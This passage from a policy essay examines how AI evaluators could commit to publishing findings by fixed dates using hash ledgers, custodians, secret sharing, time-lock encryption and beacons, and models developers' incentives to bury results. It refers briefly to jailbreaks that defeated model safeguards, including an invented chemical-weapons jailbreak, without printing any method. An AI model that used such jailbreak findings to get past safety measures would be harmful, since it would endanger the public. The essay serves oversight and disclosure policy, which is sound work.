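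In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger omitted the one flaw Anthropic had publicly identified when it launched Glasswing. That flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, now appears on Anthropic's dashboard. Garrity could spot the omission only because the flaw was already public, and no outsider could have noticed if a secret flaw had been missing.

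By September Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, each time in bulk. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, objected that this made the reveal dates misleading, because a finding's listed date could be well before readers could see it. The totals also disagreed, as the main ledger gave numbers from the public CVE catalogue for 82 flaws, while Anthropic's separate list of those numbers had 70.

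Some of the later criticism is weaker. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes all 7,349 entries as "made public", although most show the public little more than a hash, a severity rating and some dates. It also questions Anthropic's report that 94.2% of findings were real, because so many entries are duplicates or withdrawn. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, points out that this rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and that Anthropic openly counts duplicates as real. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, though VulnCheck runs a small flaw-finding project of its own.

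Anthropic confusingly uses "disclosed" on its dashboard to mean that it has told the maintainer privately. It has corrected some errors, and in November it lowered three totals after finding duplicates. The inconsistent dates and totals are a real fault in a record meant for people to check, but none of these complaints concerns a published file that failed to match its hash.

### What a hash cannot show

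Until someone releases the file behind a published hash, outsiders can't distinguish the hash from 128 characters typed at random. The hash can therefore prove only in retrospect that a finding existed. If outsiders need proof sooner, someone they trust has to read the file, hash it and confirm that the result matches the published hash.

Outsiders also can't tell from a list of hashes whether it includes every finding. By November, Anthropic's models had produced about five times as many candidate flaws as the ledger had entries. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. That limit is reasonable, since many of the other candidates may not be real flaws, but it means outsiders can't check what Anthropic left out.

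AI evaluators could do better because they usually know beforehand which tests they will run. They could publish a numbered list before testing starts, then record a commitment to each test's result in the ledger, even if the test found nothing or the developer cancelled it. If the list has twelve tests and the ledger has eleven entries, anyone can ask about the missing one. This would also reduce the risk of panic, since an entry would no longer suggest bad news. It would not catch accidental discoveries that an evaluator never recorded.

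Committing to a report's hash is useful because it stops the evaluator from changing the report later without being noticed, but it doesn't show that the report is true. The hash will still match on publication day if the evaluator graded the answers badly or invented the whole test, so someone competent still has to examine the evidence.

The remaining gap, which matters most for a deadline, is that nobody can use mathematics to force a commitment open. On 30 May, the evaluator or developer can refuse to publish the file. The public would then know that a promise had been broken, which could embarrass whoever broke it, but still wouldn't have the finding.

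### Custodians

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to deposit the file with a custodian, such as a university archive or a public agency, on 1 March, with instructions to publish it on 30 May. The custodian would check the file against the public hash on the first day, so outsiders would know that the hash matched a real document. If its instructions allowed, the custodian could also delay publishing a jailbreak that still worked.

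A single custodian may leak the file, lose it or give in to a threatened lawsuit. The developer's contract should therefore authorise the release in advance. But a contract won't protect the file from a careless archivist, and an agency that wants good relations with developers may find reasons to delay the release.

Splitting the power to open the file among several custodians reduces both risks. The evaluator encrypts the file, gives everyone the encrypted version, and divides the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The evaluator draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, with a randomly chosen slope, in this case 4, and gives each custodian one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19).

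Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and read the key, 7, where it crosses the axis. A single custodian can't work out the key, because a line through one point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. To require three custodians instead of two, the evaluator uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

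Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance of leaking its share and a 10% chance of failing to produce it on the release date. If one custodian holds the whole file, the chance of early release is 5% and the chance of no release is 10%. If five custodians hold shares of the key and any three can recover it, those chances fall to about 0.1% and 0.9%, assuming the custodians fail independently. Five agencies of one government might all obey the same order, so the evaluator should choose custodians in different countries and lines of work.

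### Time-lock encryption

Custodians can still decide not to publish. Time-lock encryption is meant to remove that choice. The evaluator publishes an encrypted file that nobody can read now but anyone can read later, without needing permission.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a way to do this in *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (1996). The evaluator multiplies two large secret primes to get n, picks a number a, and hides the key behind the value

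a^(2^t) mod n,

which means starting with a, squaring it t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut to the answer. Everyone else has to do all t squarings in order, because each one starts from the result of the last. A thousand computers are no faster than one.

The evaluator sets the delay by choosing t. If the fastest available machine does 10 million squarings a second, a delay of 90 days needs a t of about 7.8 × 10^13. Somebody with a machine ten times as fast could open the file after nine days. Speeds are hard to predict, even for the inventors. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle meant to take about 35 years, and the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor. The delay also starts only when somebody begins the work, so the file stays locked if nobody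 tries to solve the puzzle.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner also suggested that trusted agents could publish keys on set dates, and newer schemes build on that idea. In these schemes, a group of organisations runs a beacon, a service that publishes a new signed value every few seconds. The League of Entropy runs one called drand. The evaluator encrypts the file so that the value due at noon on 30 May will unlock it. No one has to spend three months computing, and the release date is accurate.

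Enough of the beacon's operators acting together could produce the value early, and the file would never open if the service closed, so the operators are custodians in a sense. But they never see the file and don't need to know it exists. To keep one finding secret, a developer would have to persuade them to stop the beacon for everyone who relies on it.

| Method | What could open the file early | What could keep it shut | Can anyone stop release? |
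|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | A leak | Refusal, loss or a court order | Yes |
| Five custodians, any three can open it | Three leaks | Three refusals or losses | Yes, if three refuse |
| Time-lock puzzle | A faster machine | Nobody does the computing | No |
| Beacon | Enough operators acting together | The service closes | Only by stopping the whole beacon |

Nobody can cancel a time-lock once other people have copies of the encrypted file. This is useful when a finding is embarrassing, but dangerous when it describes a hazard that hasn't been fixed. If the jailbreak still works on 29 May, or turns out to work on ten other companies' models, the file will still open on 30 May. The evaluator could time-lock only the headline and the method, and leave the wording of the jailbreak with custodians who release it after an independent tester has confirmed the fix. The evaluator would still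 have to be sure on 1 March that the headline was safe to publish.

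## Whether a release deadline would deter AI developers from burying findings

Custodians and time-locks can make publication hard to stop once an evaluator has stored a copy of a finding somewhere safe. They don't prevent a developer from refusing the test, insisting on a veto over publication, or waiting out the embargo while it sells the model. Whether a deadline would change that behaviour depends on how much the developer gains from silence and how sure it is that the finding will be released on time. Hardly anyone has tried such deadlines on AI findings, so the case for them relies more on reasoning than on evidence from practice.

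### How existing proposals handle timing

Most people who have designed systems for reporting AI flaws have decided who should be told about a problem, but not when the public should be told.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, for a US government coordinator that would collect reports of dangerous abilities in AI models and pass them to agencies and companies that could prepare defences. They interviewed 66 experts and listed the lack of reporting deadlines among the gaps in the current system. They cited cybersecurity rules as examples to follow, including ones that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report certain incidents and federal agencies one hour.

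Those are deadlines for telling the government. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the public to learn later, after defenders had as much time as possible. They argued that countermeasures can arrive in time only if malicious people don't yet know about the ability, or know about it but can't get a model that has it. A public release date removes the first protection by telling them about the ability. This is a good argument for caution about a model still inside the company, but it is weaker for a model already on sale, because anyone can test it.

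Longpre and Appel would let their proposed coordination center set the waiting period for sensitive flaws. They also want developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, since a publication date does little for a researcher who expects to be sued for publishing.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. People who receive reports said they badly need to know whether the finder has gone public or is about to, because it affects what they deal with first. Only two of the 12 forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, included this question. The paper's own reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, can send one report to many organisations at once, but the finder controls who receives it, and the paper leaves disclosure timelines for policymakers to consider.

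Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow a general description of a jailbreak after a fix or a set period, presumably whichever came first. They recall that embargoes in software security used to last a few months, but they don't propose a number of days for AI.

The EU's Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter appears in *AI Act Documents*, already sets a release deadline for some AI findings. Developers that sign it agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who meet certain conditions, including following the developer's published disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

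This is a short limit by software security standards, but the developer can take longer if that is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A working jailbreak for chemical weapons would surely qualify. The clause sets no maximum for the longer delay and names no outsider to decide whether it is necessary. The clause also covers only evaluators who test models after release, and a developer needn't give them access to a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

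California's SB 53 sets a much shorter deadline for reporting to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Officials may share the report with legislators and other agencies, but must first consider trade secrets and security. The deadline does not require disclosure to the public, and a jailbreak that an evaluator found in a test would probably not count as an incident.

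| Proposal or rule | Who hears first | When the public hears |
|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues, 2024 | A government coordinator, then defenders | After defenders have had as much time as possible |
| Longpre and Appel, 2025 | Every affected company, through a center | After a period the center sets and may extend |
| Longpre and colleagues, 2026 | Whoever the finder selects | Left to the finder and policymakers |
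| Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026 | Affected companies and governments together | After a fix or a period of unstated length |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Within 30 business days, with an open-ended exception |
| California's SB 53 | The state, within 15 days or 24 hours | No date |

### What silence is worth

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that an evaluator has a damaging finding about its model. A deadline should deter the developer from trying to bury the finding if four conditions hold:

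- It expects publication on the promised date.
- It can't block publication.
- Late exposure would cost it more than early candour.
- It can't avoid the finding by preventing the test.

If nobody can block publication, the finding comes out whatever the developer prefers. How the developer weighs being exposed against being candid still affects its remaining choices, such as whether to publish early, how hard to look for a way to avoid the requirement, and whether to allow another test next year.

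If a model is on the market for 180 days from the day of the report, and silence is worth the same amount each day, a 30-day delay lets the developer keep 30/180 of the total gain from silence, or about 17%. A 90-day delay lets it keep 50%, and a one-year delay all of it, because the model has left the market before anyone reads the report. On these assumptions, the 12 months that the Frontier Model Forum has suggested for sharing some vulnerabilities more widely would not discourage silence at all.

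Withholding a finding is probably worth most to a developer in the first weeks after a model's release, when customers and reviewers are most attentive and some companies sign long contracts. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the daily value of withholding a finding halves every 30 days rather than staying constant.

| Delay before publication | Share of the gain kept, if silence pays evenly | Share kept, if its value halves every 30 days |
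|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17% | 51% |
| 90 days | 50% | 89% |
| One year | 100% | 100% |

If most of the benefit of burying a finding comes early, even a 30-day embargo lets the developer keep half of it. Testing earlier would help more than shortening the deadline. If the evaluator reports 60 days before launch, a 30-day embargo ends before the product is on sale, and a 90-day embargo covers only the first 30 days on the market.

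The 180 days are also an assumption. If a flaw carries over into the next model, the developer benefits from silence for longer. The silence could end at any time if the finding leaks or someone else discovers the flaw. The developer may also use the embargo to fix the problem, in which case some of the delay benefits everyone.

The illustration also leaves out the cost of exposure. Let G be the value of silence over the model's whole commercial life of T days, and let D be the deadline in days, up to T. Let p be the chance that publication really happens on day D, and suppose that otherwise it never happens. Finally, let X be the extra cost to the developer of exposure on day D compared with candour on the first day. The developer's average gain from staying silent is

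G × (p × D/T + 1 − p) − p × X.

Silence stops paying when X is greater than

G × (D/T + (1 − p)/p).

If silence is worth $100 million in total, late exposure has to cost at least the following amounts more than candour before the developer would rather speak up:

| Deadline | Publication is certain | 90% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $17 million | $28 million | $117 million |
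| 90 days | $50 million | $61 million | $150 million |
| One year | $100 million | $111 million | $200 million |

Extending the deadline from 30 days to one year raises the required cost by $83 million, while reducing the chance of publication from 100% to 50% raises it by $100 million, whatever the deadline. In this model, a firm 90-day deadline is therefore a much better deterrent to burying findings than a 30-day deadline that the developer thinks it has a fair chance of escaping.

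### Whether developers would believe the date

A developer will judge how likely an evaluator is to release the findings partly by what the evaluator has done before, and partly by how much it needs the developer's cooperation. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies influenced its pilot. A reader commenting on METR's post concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

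METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it conceded anything important. But a developer that agrees with the reader will expect an extension whenever it asks for one, unless the contract makes publication automatic.

An easier improvement is for the evaluator to state the release date in its first message. The FLARE-AI survey found that most reporting forms have no question about whether the finder plans to publish, so a developer may otherwise handle a report without knowing that there is a release date.

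A developer's ability to block publication depends largely on contract terms. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risks, has published encouraging ones. Developers see its report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to remove results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio withholds hazardous biological information, which it identifies by using a reference set of material that models should refuse or by consulting outside experts. If it removes anything, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

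SecureBio has tested unreleased models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, under its principles, and published its own report on GPT-5.5. So at least one leading developer will work with an evaluator that insists on writing its own account. But the terms set no publication date, and SecureBio publishes its own reports only where it considers disclosure appropriate. Adding a date would be a small change to the terms, but it would remove some of SecureBio's freedom to be tactful, which may be one reason evaluators haven't rushed to add one.

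### Whether late exposure costs more than candour

A cover-up presumably looks worse than a confession, though nobody seems to have measured the difference for AI developers. A dated record should widen that difference, because readers who know that a developer received a report on 1 March can compare everything it claimed in April with what it already knew.

In California the comparison could have legal consequences. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An evaluator might report in March that a jailbreak beat the developer's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons on 83 of 100 questions. If the developer then told customers in April that those safeguards reliably stop such help, it would struggle to defend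 its statement as reasonable. The developer could avoid this problem by making no statement, so the law probably discourages exaggerated safety claims more than it discourages silence.

An agreed deadline may also reduce the blame a developer faces for disclosing a finding late. Few people blame a software vendor that fixes a flaw on day 85 of 90, because it kept to the rules. If a 90-day embargo became normal for AI findings, a developer that used all 90 days could also say it had kept to the rules. There might then be almost no penalty for waiting, and most findings would appear on the last permitted day. The deadline would still prevent burial if publication were certain, but it wouldn't encourage developers to publish early.

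A developer that announces a jailbreak looks less safe than a rival that has the same flaw but doesn't announce it. Publishing results for several companies on the same day would reduce this disadvantage, as would the per-model statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

### Whether the developer could avoid the finding

The condition most likely to fail is that the developer can't avoid the finding, although this depends a lot on the kind of finding. A developer can't do much to prevent people from finding jailbreaks in a model that anyone can use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, one of several found in the most advanced models. But outsiders see evidence about a company's internal monitoring, or about how quickly AI is accelerating its research, only if the company lets them in. The company can also stop the work,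 as Anthropic did when it dropped METR's planned check of its computing budget.

Lawmakers have begun to require outside scrutiny. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This will make it harder for those developers to avoid outside auditors. But a compliance audit doesn't have to test for jailbreaks, and a summary can leave out much of what the auditor found.

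The EU's Code comes closer to requiring the relevant tests. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or they search early and find nobody qualified. One example the Code gives of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that wanted to avoid outsiders could offer unattractive terms and report that nobody suitable had applied. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, but it would make that judgement itself.

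Keeping test questions from the developer may also help. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. This mainly protects the test, but it also gives the developer less warning that a test is going badly, which would make it harder to cancel before a bad result.

### Refusing access and choosing gentler evaluators

If METR's pilot had included a fixed publication date, one or two of the four companies might have declined to take part. This is a serious drawback, because a developer can still fix a problem that only it and METR know about.

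Suppose four developers each allow tests that produce three findings. Under loose terms, they let half of the findings be published, so the public sees six. Under a strict deadline, one developer refuses to take part, and all nine findings from the other three are published. If two developers refused, the public would see six findings under either rule. This calculation overstates the strict rule's advantage, since the developers that refuse are likely to be those with the most to hide. But it shows that a strict deadline can make more findings public even if some developers refuse to take part.

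A developer may also stay in the system and choose an evaluator that asks easier questions. As a remedy, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum getting it started. An evaluator paid from the fund wouldn't depend on one company for its fee. But METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic, and the main pressure it described in its pilot was the need for access rather than money. A fund would relieve that pressure only if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator and the developer had to give that evaluator access.

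It would also help if every respected evaluator insisted on a publication date, because a developer then couldn't get a credible assessment without one. SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum already share a standard that covers access, conflicts of interest and control over analysis, and they could add this requirement to it. A new evaluator could still offer assessments without a publication date, and many customers wouldn't know the difference.

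### Testing less and writing less down

A company that fears lawsuits may prefer not to know about its models' risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a warning by legal scholars that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this fear partly explains why developers leave jailbreak reports unanswered. A release deadline could increase the fear, because plaintiffs would get the record on a known date.

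If the deadline runs from the day the evaluator sends the report, the developer gains no advantage by not replying. The evaluator also keeps its own copy, so the developer gains little by writing nothing down. These protections work only for outside tests. A deadline that covers only outside findings gives the developer a reason to move sensitive tests in-house, where it can stop them as soon as the results look bad.

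Broad protection from lawsuits would reduce developers' fear of liability, but also their incentive to fix problems. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, but later backed away from it after a public backlash. A narrower law might stop plaintiffs from using the mere fact that a company commissioned a test as evidence of negligence, while leaving the company liable if it ignored the result. Some companies would still prefer not to know about problems, but the risk of lawsuits would be a weaker excuse for not testing.

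### Extensions and permission to wait

A developer that can't avoid a deadline may try to extend it repeatedly, as successive presidents did with the Kennedy records. Developers could use the EU's "exceptionally necessary" exception in the same way if they decide for themselves when it applies. As with state secrets, release should be the default and an outsider should decide on any delay.

Developers and evaluators might also treat the deadline as permission to wait. Some findings involve no hazard or trade secret, and an evaluator might otherwise have published them immediately. If the contract gives the developer 90 days, a cautious evaluator may hold them until then. The EU Code creates some of this pressure to wait, because its protection against retaliation depends on following the developer's disclosure procedure, which can include a delay of up to 30 business days.

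To avoid this, the contract could give the evaluator the right to publish immediately unless the developer identifies a specific danger or protected fact, with the deadline serving only as the latest publication date. Most developers will probably still want a few weeks to check for mistakes and write a reply. That delay seems reasonable for the sake of an accurate report, but in some cases the public would learn of findings later than it does now.

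### One protocol, from 1 March 2027

The following protocol illustrates how the parts could be combined. No developer or evaluator has adopted it, and the periods are judgement calls. Its example is the invented jailbreak that gets a hosted model to answer 83 of 100 questions about chemical weapons.

| Date | What happens | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The evaluator reports to the developer and gives custodians a copy | Everything |
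| 8 March, day 7 | The evaluator publishes a notice with the model's name and the later dates | The subject and the result |
| 31 March, day 30 | The evaluator publishes the headline result and the developer's reply | The full method and all hazardous detail |
| 30 May, day 90 | The custodians publish the full report without hazardous detail | The jailbreak's wording, if it still works, and the chemistry |
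| 1 March 2028, then yearly | An outside panel reviews whatever is still closed | Items for which the panel publishes a reason |

Before testing, the parties sign the contract, in which the developer agrees to all five steps and gives up any right to approve the reports. The notice of 8 March contains very little information, but because of it readers can complain on 1 April if nothing has appeared. The evaluator also publishes a hash commitment to each part of the report.

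On 31 March, readers learn the score, its margin of error, whether it crosses a danger threshold the developer set in advance, and whether the developer has fixed the problem. This step matters most for deterrence. If the gain from silence builds evenly over 180 days and the headline causes most of the lost sales, the developer keeps about 17% of that gain. If the date were 30 May, it would keep half.

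The report of 30 May explains how the evaluator wrote the questions, graded the answers and checked the developer's fix. Like SecureBio's reports, it states whether the withheld detail affects the conclusions. The jailbreak's wording is published once an independent tester has confirmed the fix, or once the developer has retired the model and the jailbreak works on no other model still in service. The chemical instructions have no release date and are subject only to the yearly review.

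A developer that wants more time for the headline or the full report must apply to the panel at least 14 days before the relevant date. For the full report, that means by 16 May. The panel can grant up to 30 days and publishes the new date, with a reason specific enough for outsiders to tell when it no longer applies. If the panel hasn't decided by 30 May, the custodians publish. A second extension requires new evidence, so the developer can't keep delaying release on the same grounds.

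If the developer fixes the jailbreak on 20 March, the headline describes a flaw and a quick repair, which is fairly good publicity. If the repair takes until 20 August, attackers know for 142 days that a jailbreak for chemical questions exists, though they don't know the wording. If the headline doubled the rate of rediscovery from once to twice a year, the chance that somebody else found the jailbreak in that time would rise from 32% to 54%. Those rates are invented, but the added risk is real, and the panel should delay the headline if the flaw is dangerous enough.

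### Where the protocol could still fail

The clock starts when the evaluator reports a finding, so an evaluator under pressure can delay the report or call it preliminary. Starting the clock on the last day of testing would limit this, but the evaluator could still drop an awkward claim before writing anything. METR chose to leave some unflattering claims out of its pilot report, and a deadline wouldn't affect that kind of judgement.

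The developer could also withdraw before there is a finding. The contract could replace METR's silent exit with a public notice that the company had withdrawn. Withdrawal would prove nothing by itself, but readers would know to ask about it. Some companies would refuse those terms.

Much depends on the panel, whose members need enough time and an understanding of both weapons and AI models. Many people with that knowledge have worked for a developer or hope to. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that their proposed coordinator would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 for each. A panel that heard only disputes would probably cost less. Even $8 million is under 2% of the revenue at which the Illinois law begins to apply, and the companies could share the cost. But if they paid for the panel directly, they might also decide how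 well to staff it.

The panel could fall into renewing every secret each year without reading it. This would do little harm in the case of the chemical instructions, but it would matter more if a developer had persuaded the panel that some embarrassing part of the method was hazardous. Changing the reviewers every few years and publishing the number of items they open would make this neglect easier to see, although it wouldn't force them to open anything.

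A developer might seek a court order in late March to stop the headline from being published. If the evaluator had used a time-lock, the order would come too late to prevent its release, but the evaluator might still be liable for damages. The contract should therefore state that publishing on the agreed dates does not breach any duty of confidence.

The developer could also meet every release deadline in 2027 and then refuse the evaluator's next request in 2028. METR designed its pilot to be repeated periodically, and a company could decline each time. A contract for the first assessment can't prevent this, but a law could if it required developers to admit outside evaluators and didn't let them choose which ones.
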